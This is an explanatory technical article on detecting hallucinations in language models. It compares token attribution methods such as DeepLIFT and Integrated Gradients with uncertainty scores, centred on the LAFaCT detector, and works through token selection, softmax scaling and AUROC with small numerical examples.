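# Finding the tokens behind a factual error: attribution methods compared with uncertainty scores

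## Tokens, factual errors and the detectors that look for them

Hallucination detection is the task of judging whether text from a large language model is false, or unsupported by the source it should follow. Detectors usually give a whole answer one score, but often only a single name or number in a false answer is wrong. To build better detectors, or to show readers where an answer went wrong, researchers therefore look for the few tokens (words or pieces of words, the units a language model reads and writes) behind the error. One family of techniques, attribution, takes a number that a neural network has computed and divides it among the input words. A simpler alternative is to pick the words to which the model gave a low probability. In *LAFaCT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of selection inside the same detector.

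The word "hallucination" covers several faults. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, separate factuality hallucinations, which contradict the facts or invent them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instruction, the supplied text or the answer's own logic. A plain factual contradiction is the easiest case to analyze. For example, if someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, it might answer, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, the country's largest city." This fails to answer the question correctly because of one word, "Sydney", which should be "Canberra". The clause after the comma makes a separate claim that the question didn't ask about, and whether it is true depends on the official boundary used, since Sydney has more people than Melbourne under one and slightly fewer under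 another.

### How a model writes an answer

The model first splits the question into tokens and looks up an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the token regardless of context. A stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions into later ones, and a small network transforms the result. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer outputs for one token. Llama-2-7B, an open model often used in this research, has 32 layers. If "country's" is two tokens and every other word and punctuation mark in the Sydney answer is one, the answer has 13 tokens and the model produces 416 hidden states for it (13 × 32).

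To write the next token, the model takes the final layer's hidden state at the last position and turns it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o h^{(L)}_{n-1} + b_o)$$

Here $x_{<n}$ is the text so far and $h^{(L)}_{n-1}$ is the hidden state of the latest token at the last layer, $L$. The learned weights $W_o$ and $b_o$ produce a raw score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which form the next-token probability distribution. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might assign 0.85 to "Sydney", 0.12 to "Canberra" and the remaining 0.03 to all other tokens combined. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes a new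 distribution for the next one.

Information travels only from left to right, so the distribution that produced "Sydney" came from the hidden state at "is". The model computes the hidden state at "Sydney" only after the word is in the text, and that state helps predict the comma that follows.

### The wrong token, the unsure token and the token a detector relies on

"Sydney" is the token that makes the answer false. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for such tokens. A token passes if changing it, and disregarding whatever comes after it, changes whether the answer is correct. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" makes the answer correct, so "Sydney" passes. Replacing "Australia" with "New South Wales" makes the sentence true, but it still does not answer the question, so "Australia" fails. Orgad and colleagues call the tokens that pass "exact answer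 tokens". True answers have them too, so the wider term "fact-critical token" is useful for any generated token that determines whether the answer is true or false. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using a linguistic theory that separates the core elements of a described situation from the peripheral ones. In a long reply about the capital of South Carolina, "Columbia" is core, and the closing text about government, culture and education is peripheral.

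An uncertain token, by contrast, is one that received little probability, or one at a point where the probability was spread over many candidates. If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.85, the model was fairly sure of it. After the comma, the sentence could have gone on with "the", "a", "which" or "home", so "the" might have had only 0.30. The least expected token in the answer would then be an article. Kang and colleagues note that deep learning models can be confident and wrong, but they also cite evidence that language models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when they are uncertain, so low probability remains a sensible clue. One problem is that a probability carries no information about the alternatives. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, contrast a model choosing between "big" and "small" with one choosing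 between "big" and "huge". The probabilities may be identical in both cases, but only the choice between "big" and "small" changes the claim.

A detector that learns from labelled answers relies on whatever separates false from true in its training data, so the token it relies on may not be the false word. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) lists spurious correlates among the risks of classifiers that read hidden states. If false answers in the training data ended in a boastful aside more often than true ones, the detector could give more weight to "largest" than to "Sydney".

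Luo and colleagues found that such classifiers use different information for different answers. They blocked attention from the key words of the question to every later position, which changed the classifier's verdict for some answers but hardly affected it for others. Since they sorted the answers by whether the verdict flipped, the two groups exist partly by definition. A further test supports the division. When they removed the question altogether, the answers whose verdicts had survived the blocking again kept nearly the same scores. For those answers, the classifier was using the answer's own text without comparing it to the question.

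With invented numbers, the three properties can fall on three different tokens of the Sydney answer:

| Token | Probability when written | Share of the detector's verdict | Makes the answer false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.85 | 25% | Yes |
| the (after the comma) | 0.30 | 5% | No |
| largest | 0.60 | 50% | No |

### What a detector has access to

Detectors differ in how much of the model they can inspect. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, sort them into three kinds.

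A black-box detector uses only text. It may ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and compare the replies. If a model asked for the capital of Australia replies "Sydney" three times and "Canberra" twice, the disagreement would count against the answer. But the detector would miss the error if all five replies were "Sydney", because they agree. Wang and colleagues name this failure on consistent errors as a main weakness of the approach, along with the computation needed to generate the extra replies.

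Grey-box detectors use the probability that the model assigns to each token it writes, and often the probabilities of a few runners-up. Goldshtein and colleagues use the ten most probable candidates at each step. Commercial services commonly expose these probabilities, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026). These detectors can miss an error when the model is overconfident, as the 0.85 for "Sydney" illustrates.

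White-box detectors use a model's hidden states, attention patterns or both. A typical one is a probing classifier, a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of answers they have already labelled true or false. It requires access to the model's internals, which in practice usually means running the model on one's own machines, and the developers of frontier models do not release hidden states. As a partial workaround, Wang and colleagues fed biographies written by GPT-3, a closed model, into open models and read the hidden states there. Those states come from the open models as they read the text, so they don't show what happened inside GPT-3 as it wrote.

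The boundaries between these kinds are not firm. *Mycelium* (2026) uses only two classes and counts uncertainty methods as white-box. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they scatter. Li and colleagues classify it as grey-box, but Goldshtein and colleagues classify it as black-box and point out that one version needs only the text. Attribution methods that work through a network's internal calculations are white-box because they need the weights.

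Most detectors of all three kinds produce one result for the whole answer, although some work on sentences, named entities or single factual claims. The training labels usually apply to the whole answer too. For example, a label of "false" on the Sydney answer covers all 13 tokens together and doesn't identify which ones make it false.

### Why detectors select tokens

White-box detectors commonly read the hidden state of the last token, because attention gives that position access to everything before it. In the Sydney answer the last token is the full stop after "city". Its hidden state can carry a trace of "Sydney", but that trace may no longer be strong seven tokens later, or two hundred tokens later in a longer reply. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) observes that models often give the answer in their first sentence, and so reads the hidden state at the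 end of that sentence instead. Other researchers read the last token of the question. That hidden state is computed before the answer, so it is the same whether the model goes on to write "Sydney" or "Canberra", and Orgad and colleagues reject it for this reason as a basis for judging a particular reply. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, object more generally that the most informative token appears in different places in different answers, so a fixed position will sometimes miss it.

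Using every token avoids that risk but can dilute the sign of an error. Suppose only "Sydney" shows a sign of falsehood, with strength 1, and the other 12 tokens show none. The average over the answer is about 0.08. In an answer of 130 tokens it would be below 0.01, and random variation among the other tokens could easily hide it.

Another option is to judge each token separately and flag the answer if any token fails. This is one of five options that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out in *What are Models Thinking about?* for the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin, located besides Mississippi river". The other four use the first token, the last token, an aggregate over all tokens, or short sliding windows. Judging each token separately keeps a single error visible, but false alarms become more likely as answers get longer. If a harmless token has a 1% chance of failing, independently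 of its neighbours, a true answer of 13 tokens has a 12% chance of being wrongly flagged, and one of 130 tokens has a 73% chance.

This is the reason for selecting tokens first and judging afterwards. Selection may not help, though, so its benefit has to be measured. Given enough labelled answers, a detector that reads the full sequence could in principle learn to ignore the filler, and a selector that discards "Sydney" is worse than no selector.

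To select tokens, Orgad and colleagues had another language model pick out the exact answer. Niu and colleagues criticise this because the result depends on how capable the other model is. Their own method learns to select and detect at the same time. It treats an answer as a bag of tokens and assumes that a false answer contains at least a few bad tokens and a true answer contains none. During training, the detector scores every token, keeps roughly the top tenth (two tokens for the Sydney answer), and learns to score the kept tokens higher in false answers than in true ones. Selecting by uncertainty needs no such training, only the model's probabilities. LAFaCT selects by attribution, starting from a classifier's prediction about the answer and working back to the tokens.

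### Attribution, its target and its baseline

Attribution divides one output number, called the attribution target, among the inputs that produced it. The result depends on which number is the target. Suppose a classifier reads the Sydney answer and gives it a 0.30 probability of being factual. With this as the target, attribution shows how much each token of the answer contributed to the 0.30. If the target is instead the 0.85 probability that the language model gave to "Sydney" when it wrote the word, attribution shows how much each earlier token, such as "capital" or "Australia", contributed. "Sydney" itself receives no share because it is the output being explained, not an input.

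Many methods measure a token's contribution by comparing the real input with a baseline meant to carry no information. Wang and colleagues use padding tokens, the filler that brings texts of unequal length to the same size. If the classifier gives padding a factuality probability of 0.70 and the Sydney answer 0.30, the method has a drop of 0.40 to divide among the tokens. With the invented shares in the table above, "largest" would account for 0.20 of the drop, "Sydney" for 0.10 and the second "the" for 0.02, leaving 0.08 for the rest. Only some methods guarantee that the shares add up to the whole difference. A different baseline would give a different drop, and perhaps a different ranking of the tokens.

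### AUROC, the usual measure of a detector

Papers on hallucination detection mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random false answer a higher hallucination score than a random true one. For example, two false answers might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a false and a true answer, the false answer scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% on average, and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

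The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 83%. Using a detector still requires choosing a threshold above which to flag an answer. In this example, a threshold of 0.45 would catch one false answer, miss the other and flag a true one. The AUROC also doesn't depend on which tokens the scores came from. A detector that always relied on tokens like "largest" could still reach 100% if every false answer scored higher than every true one.

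## Tracing a factuality classifier's verdict back to tokens

LAFaCT judges an answer in two stages. First, a small classifier uses one hidden state to estimate the probability that the answer is factual, and attribution divides that estimate among the answer's tokens. Then a separate network uses the hidden states of the tokens with high attribution scores to decide whether the answer is false. Wang and colleagues call the small classifier a proxy because its estimate is used only for attribution, not as the final verdict. Each step from the proxy to the final decision loses some information.

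### The proxy classifier

The procedure starts with the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer, which is layer 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. In the Sydney answer, the last token is the full stop, and its hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The proxy can respond to "Sydney" only if information about the word has reached that position by layer 16. Luo and colleagues, citing Orgad and colleagues, note that classifiers detect errors best from the exact answer tokens, but the proxy cannot start from those tokens because the first stage is meant to find them.

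Using the middle layer for every model reduces detection performance only slightly. When Wang and colleagues instead searched for the best layer for each of four models on two datasets, the complete detector's AUROC rose by 0.56 points or less in seven of the eight cases and by 1.94 points in the eighth.

The proxy is a two-layer neural network with 512 units in its hidden layer. Wang and colleagues trained it for 20 passes over a set of answers, with one true-or-false label for each whole answer. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 labeled the answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common human falsehoods. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an answer counted as factual only if its final number was right.

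TruthfulQA leaves slightly more than 500 answers for training, while the first layer of the proxy alone has about 2.1 million weights (4,096 × 512). A network that large can easily fit accidental patterns in so few examples, and attribution would then select the tokens behind those patterns. Wang and colleagues also tried three other proxies, including a plain logistic regression, and the full detector's AUROC changed little, which suggests that the detector does not depend on one particular proxy. The proxies may still select different tokens, since different selections can produce similar AUROCs. Wang and colleagues do not compare the selections.

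### From the probability to a score for each token

DeepLIFT traces the proxy's probability that the answer is factual back to the answer's tokens. It compares the values inside the network on the real input with those on a baseline input made of padding embeddings. It then passes the difference backwards through the proxy and the lower 16 layers of the language model to the answer's token embeddings.

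Padding is one of several possible baselines. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on text classifiers after planting tokens that they knew the classifiers relied on. They compared baselines of zeros with baselines of special tokens and concluded that the choice can significantly affect how well a method finds the planted tokens. Wang and colleagues report results only for padding.

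DeepLIFT gives a contribution for every number in every embedding. For Llama-2-7B that means 4,096 contributions per token, or 53,248 for the 13 tokens of the Sydney answer. LAFaCT reduces them to one score per token with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If $a_{ik}$ is the contribution of the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $i$, and each embedding has $d$ numbers, the score is

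$$S_i = \lVert a_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{ik}^2}$$

A softmax over the $n$ tokens of the response then turns these scores into shares:

$$C_i = \frac{\exp(S_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(S_j)}$$

Wang and colleagues call $C_i$ the token's Factual Criticality. The first stage ends with Top-p selection, which ranks the tokens by $C_i$ and takes them from the top until their shares add up to at least $p$, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.8. The second stage does not receive the remaining tokens' hidden states.

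### The missing sign

When the target is the factual probability, a positive contribution pushes the proxy towards "true" and a negative one pushes it towards "false". The L2 norm squares the contributions, which removes their signs.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers each, and that the proxy gave padding a factual probability of 0.70 and the Sydney answer 0.30, as in the earlier example. Four of the tokens might then have these invented contributions:

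| Token | First number | Second number | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Sydney | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| capital | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| Australia | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

"Sydney" and "capital" get the same score, even though "Sydney" lowers the probability by 0.10 and "capital" raises it by 0.10. "Australia" ties with "largest" for the highest score, even though its two contributions cancel, leaving no net effect.

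Such reversals happen with real classifiers too. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" received the highest score under the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest under two methods that keep the sign. The two kinds of score would give a developer opposite impressions of whether the classifier used the name as evidence for its prediction.

How much the sign of a token's score matters depends on how the scores are used. The second stage of LAFaCT has to identify true answers as well as false ones, so a token that strongly raises the factual probability may be as useful to it as one that lowers it. Someone who wants to highlight the mistake for a reader needs the sign, because without it the highlighted word may be the one that most raised the proxy's factual probability.

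*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) also provides evidence in favour of the L2 norm. Zaman and Belinkov trained two multilingual models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that a good attribution method should give similar scores to corresponding words in a sentence and its translation, so they measured the rank correlation of scores between English and four other languages. For Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input number by the sensitivity of the output to that number, the correlation was 0.72 with the L2 norm and only 0.06 with a signed average. For Integrated Gradients, it was 0.61 with the norm and 0.19 with the average. This may be because adding thousands of positive and negative contributions leaves a small remainder that is easily disturbed.

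However, a method's scores can be very consistent across translations and still have nothing to do with why the model gave its verdict. In the same experiment, a method that uses only the size of a layer's activations, and not the model's prediction, reached 0.70. Zaman and Belinkov did not test DeepLIFT, and their models were classifiers much smaller than Llama-2-7B.

Keeping the sign is possible in a setting close to LAFaCT's. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained a linear classifier on the hidden state of the final token to produce a hallucination score, then attributed this score to parts of the model, such as attention heads, rather than to tokens. Multiplying each part's output by the gradient of the score gave a signed contribution, which is positive if the part raises the score. Researchers can check a contribution by scaling the part's output. If the contribution is 0.5, scaling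 the output up by 10% should raise the score by about 0.05. An L2 norm of 0.5 can't be used to predict the size of the change or even its direction.

### How many tokens Top-p keeps

Another problem is that the softmax depends on the differences between scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the shares, even though the ranking and ratios stay the same.

If one token in a ten-token answer scores 0.5 and the other nine score 0.05, the softmax gives the high-scoring token only 14.8% of the total and each of the others 9.5%, despite the tenfold difference in scores. Top-p has to keep eight tokens to reach 80%. If all ten scores are ten times larger, the high-scoring token gets 90.9% and Top-p keeps only that one. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores is simpler and would keep seven tokens in both cases.

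The scale of the scores is hard to predict. DeepLIFT's contributions are meant to add up to the difference between the proxy's outputs on the answer and on the baseline, and a probability can't change by more than 1. If "largest" lowers the probability by 0.20 and this effect is spread evenly over the token's 4,096 contributions, their L2 norm is only about 0.003. With scores that small, the softmax is almost flat, and Top-p would keep 11 of the 13 tokens in the Sydney answer. If the contributions are instead large but mostly cancel out, the norm can be many times greater and the selection much narrower.

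The proxy's confidence can also change the scale of the scores. Wang and colleagues tried Input × Gradient, among other methods, in place of DeepLIFT. If the probability $q$ comes from a sigmoid, the usual output function of a two-way classifier, every Input × Gradient contribution includes the factor $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99. A confident verdict would therefore shrink all the scores, flatten the softmax and make Top-p keep more tokens, regardless of how many tokens matter. Attributing the raw score that goes into the sigmoid would avoid this factor. Bastings and colleagues include the choice between raw scores and probabilities among the details that can affect an attribution method's performance. DeepLIFT uses differences instead of slopes, which should weaken the effect, but the limited range of a probability still constrains its contributions.

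Answer length matters too. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) contains a proof that if scores stay within a fixed range, the softmax share of every item shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. The reason is simple. If all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, then no share can be larger than

$$\frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

The authors were concerned with attention inside language models, but the result holds for any softmax, including the one over $S_i$ if the scores have fixed limits. Extending the example from ten tokens to 130 shows the effect:

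| Scores | Kept from 10 tokens | Kept from 130 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.5, the rest at 0.05 | 8 | 104 |
| One token at 5, the rest at 0.5 | 1 | 87 |

With the larger scores, the same high-scoring token is the only one selected in the short answer, but 86 others are selected with it in the long one. Wang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 64 tokens on two of their question-answering datasets, 128 on TruthfulQA and 256 on GSM8K, so $p = 0.8$ may select very different numbers of tokens from one dataset to another.

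Wang and colleagues do not report what share of tokens LAFaCT keeps, and they do not test other values of $p$. Their plot of the distribution of Factual Criticality on TruthfulQA gives a partial indication. Its axis ends at 17.5%, so if the plot leaves out no extreme values, Top-p always keeps at least five tokens there, since four could hold at most 70% of the total. The plot also shows clearly higher values for tokens that GPT-4 had marked as important than for other tokens, which would be surprising if the softmax were almost flat. LAFaCT therefore probably does not reduce a TruthfulQA answer to a single word, but it could keep a small fraction of the tokens or most of them.

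### From the selected tokens to a decision

The second stage goes back to the middle layer and collects the hidden states of the selected tokens in their original order. To each one it adds an encoding of the token's relative position, which preserves information about the gaps left by discarded tokens, and then compresses each result to 512 numbers. A bidirectional gated recurrent unit, a network that updates a running summary as it processes items one by one, then processes the sequence once in each direction. It outputs a single vector of 512 numbers for the whole answer.

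Wang and colleagues trained this network on groups of three answers, two with the same label and one with the opposite label. Training pushes the vectors of the two matching answers to point in similar directions and the third vector to point in a different one. To classify a new answer, LAFaCT compares the answer's vector with the stored vectors of the training answers and finds the five closest factual answers and the five closest false ones. It then labels the new answer according to which group has the higher average similarity. For example, an answer with an average similarity of 0.8 to its false neighbours and 0.6 to its factual ones would be labelled false.

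LAFaCT uses the Factual Criticality scores only to select tokens and does not weight the selected tokens by score when it passes them to the recurrent network. The final output is again one score for the whole answer, so it does not show where an error lies. Highlighting tokens therefore requires returning to the first-stage scores, which explain the proxy's estimate and not the final decision. For example, if the proxy gave the Sydney answer a high factual probability but the second stage judged it false, the highlighted tokens would not explain the false verdict.

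Discarding a token does not remove all of its information. Even if Top-p drops "Sydney", the hidden state at "largest" can still contain some information about it. A poor selection therefore harms detection less than it otherwise would, and good detection is only indirect evidence that the right tokens were selected.

The recurrent network improves performance beyond what token selection alone achieves. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with an average of the selected tokens' features, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B fell from 88.23% to 85.71% on TruthfulQA and from 87.07% to 85.16% on GSM8K.

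### Attributing the question, the answer or the hidden states

LAFaCT attributes the proxy's estimate only to the embeddings of the answer, although the question also influences the estimate. Wang and colleagues compared this choice with two alternatives, keeping the rest of the detector. One extended attribution to the tokens of the prompt. The other stayed with the answer but attributed the estimate to its hidden states instead of its embeddings. The AUROCs were as follows, in per cent:

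| What receives the attribution | TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, Llama-2-7B | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the answer | 88.23 | 88.50 | 87.07 | 89.25 |
| Embeddings of the prompt and the answer | 83.46 | 84.03 | 83.18 | 85.49 |
| Hidden states of the answer | 87.18 | 87.62 | 86.34 | 89.32 |

Including the prompt lowered the AUROC by 3.8 to 4.8 points in all four cases, and Wang and colleagues conclude that prompt tokens act as noise. This is probably because the question's hidden states do not depend on the answer, so they cannot separate a right reply from a wrong one. Any prompt tokens in the 80% also leave less room for answer tokens, and including the prompt spreads the softmax over more tokens.

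Leaving the prompt out improves detection but makes the attribution less complete because, as Luo and colleagues found, some verdicts depend on key words in the question. If the proxy gives the Sydney answer a low probability because "Sydney" clashes with "capital" and "Australia" in the question, those two words get no score, so the scores over the answer explain only part of the estimate.

The differences between embeddings and hidden states are much smaller. Embeddings did better in three cases, by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and hidden states did better by 0.07 in the fourth. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over three random seeds but give no margins of error, and the TruthfulQA test set contains only about 204 answers, so gaps of this size may be due to chance.

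It is also unclear what the comparison with hidden states measured. Wang and colleagues describe these as the hidden states "in the corresponding layer". If this is the layer that the proxy reads, every token except the last would have a contribution of exactly zero, because the standard proxy takes only the last token's state as input. The choice among those other tokens would then be arbitrary. The comparison makes sense if it used an earlier layer or a proxy that reads all the tokens, but the description specifies neither.

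### The added running time

Attribution requires a backward pass through half of the language model, yet LAFaCT adds little to the time that a model spends writing an answer. Wang and colleagues measured this on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Time to write an answer | Time added by LAFaCT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.49 s | 0.14 s | 5.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.47 s | 0.28 s | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.74 s | 0.23 s | 8.4% |

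Most of the time LAFaCT adds goes into extracting hidden states and attributing the proxy's estimate. MIND, a detector that reads hidden states without attribution, added 0.13 or 0.14 seconds on all three models. LAFaCT added only slightly more than MIND on the smallest model, but twice as much as MIND on Llama-2-13B. SelfCheckGPT, which generates several further answers and compares them, added 3.49 seconds on Llama-2-7B, longer than it took to write the original answer.

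These figures exclude the work of labelling answers and training both networks before detection. They also exclude memory use, though a backward pass generally has to hold the intermediate results of the layers it passes through. The stored training vectors need little memory by comparison, about 20 megabytes for 10,000 of them.

### A signed version in FaithSCAN

*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to explain a detector's verdict, not to select tokens for a second stage. The detector classifies answers that vision-language models give to questions about images. Its inputs are each answer token's log-probability and hidden state, the entropy of the distribution the token came from, and representations of the image. From these, it computes a probability $\hat{y}$ that the answer is a hallucination.

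To explain $\hat{y}$, Tong and colleagues multiply each input number by its gradient and add up the products for each token $t$ and each kind of information $f$:

$$G_{t,f} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_{t,f,k}}\, x_{t,f,k}$$

This is the Input × Gradient method with the sign kept. Since the target is the probability of a hallucination, a positive value counts towards "false". Tong and colleagues say a positive value means that increasing the feature increases that probability, but this is wrong for features with negative values. For example, log-probabilities are never above zero. If a token's log-probability is −2 and its gradient is −0.05, the product is +0.10, but raising the log-probability towards zero would make a hallucination verdict less likely. The positive value here means that the token's low probability counted against the answer.

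In their figure, Tong and colleagues show one answer, in which the model Qwen3-VL-8B called a chair a stool because it overlooked the backrest. The mistaken part of the answer has strong positive contributions, which they take as a sign that the detector's reasons match human intuition. The example shows that signed attribution can single out a wrong phrase, but not how often it does. One of the datasets they used, HalLoc-VQA, marks hallucinations token by token, but they do not report how well their attributions agree with these marks.

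The attribution also stops at the detector's inputs, whereas LAFaCT's continues down to the embeddings. A high value at "stool" shows that the detector relied on the features recorded at that position. The hidden state there combines information from the image, the question and the preceding words, and the figure cannot separate these sources. Tong and colleagues leave the image features out of the figure because they found these features difficult to map back to regions of the picture. On POPE, a dataset of questions about whether an image contains an object, adding the image features improved detection significantly, so an explanation based on text alone could leave out much of the reason for a verdict.

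## How the attribution methods calculate a token's score

LAFaCT uses DeepLIFT to divide the proxy's factual probability among the tokens of an answer. Wang and colleagues also ran the detector with Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM in place of DeepLIFT. All four methods work backwards through the network from the output, but they can give the same token very different scores.

In the formulas below, $F$ is the function that computes the attribution target, such as the factual probability, from the input $x$. The input is a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, which for LAFaCT are all the numbers in the token embeddings. The baseline input is $x'$, and $A_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$. Each token has thousands of contributions, one for each number in its embedding, and LAFaCT later combines them into one score.

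### Input × Gradient

The simplest method multiplies each input number by its gradient:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. A forward pass runs the network and stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then works back from the output to the input, multiplying the rates of change of successive operations, which gives the gradients for all the input numbers at once.

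For a linear function such as $F = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ the result is exact, because $2x_1$ is precisely what $x_1$ adds to the output. In a neural network, however, the gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a small example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

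The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Input × Gradient gives $x$ a score of 0, even though changing $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation.

Input × Gradient can also give a score that is far too high. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$ the output, the gradient and the score are all 0. At $x = 10.1$ the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 10.1.

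Input × Gradient has no explicit baseline, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly measures contributions against an input of zeros. For text, this means all-zero embeddings, which may differ from the embedding of a padding token.

### Completeness

An attribution method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline:

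$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta. In the earlier example, where padding had a factual probability of 0.70 and the Sydney answer 0.30, the contributions of a complete method must add up to −0.40. Input × Gradient is not complete in general. In the two examples above, its contributions added up to 0 when the output changed by 1, and to 10.1 when it changed by 0.1.

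Complete methods can divide the same total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zeros. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of this increase to $x_1$. The Shapley method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their real ones, assigns half to each input. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. For a classifier that needs two correct details before it accepts an answer, the choice of method would determine whether one detail or both receive credit.

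A complete method can also misrepresent what the network does. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which adapts DeepLIFT to an image-recognition model, describes completeness as an accounting property that does not by itself make an attribution faithful.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by collecting gradients along the way from the baseline to the input, not only at the end. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as

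$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the method multiplies it by the change in $x_i$. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change.

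In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which matches the change in the output.

Software usually cannot compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking whether the contributions add up to the difference in output, and increasing $m$ if they do not.

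The saturation example shows the approximation error. If the software takes the gradient at the end of each step and sets it to 0 at the bend, $x = 1$, the score is 0.90 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step gives exactly 1 with any even number of steps.

Paths other than the straight line from the baseline to the input also give complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal contributions to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that a method supported by such a proof still rests on assumptions, because the proof limits in advance which methods are considered.

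### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT compares the network's intermediate values on the input with those on the baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference. For any quantity $y$ inside the network, $\Delta y$ is its value on the input minus its value on the baseline. Each operation has a multiplier, which is the amount of the change in its output that DeepLIFT assigns to each unit of change in its input. Two rules cover the standard operations of a simple network.

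The Linear rule applies to weighted sums. If $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the multiplier from $x_i$ to $y$ is the weight $w_i$, the same as the ordinary gradient. The Rescale rule applies to activation functions with a single input, $y = g(z)$. Its multiplier is the ratio of the two changes:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{g(z) - g(z')}{z - z'}$$

When $z$ and $z'$ are nearly equal, the rule uses the gradient to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The backward pass multiplies together the multipliers along each route from an input number to the output, then sums these products over all routes. The input number's contribution is this sum times $x_i - x_i'$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this amounts to an ordinary backward pass in which the ratio above replaces the slope of each activation function.

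The saturation example has three operations:

| Operation | Value at the baseline, $x' = 0$ | Value at $x = 2$ | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 1 - x$ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| $r = \max(0, z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| $f = 1 - r$ | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The product of the three multipliers is 0.5. Since $x$ changed by 2, its contribution is 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients. The ordinary gradient of the middle operation at $x = 2$ is 0, so Input × Gradient gives $x$ a score of 0.

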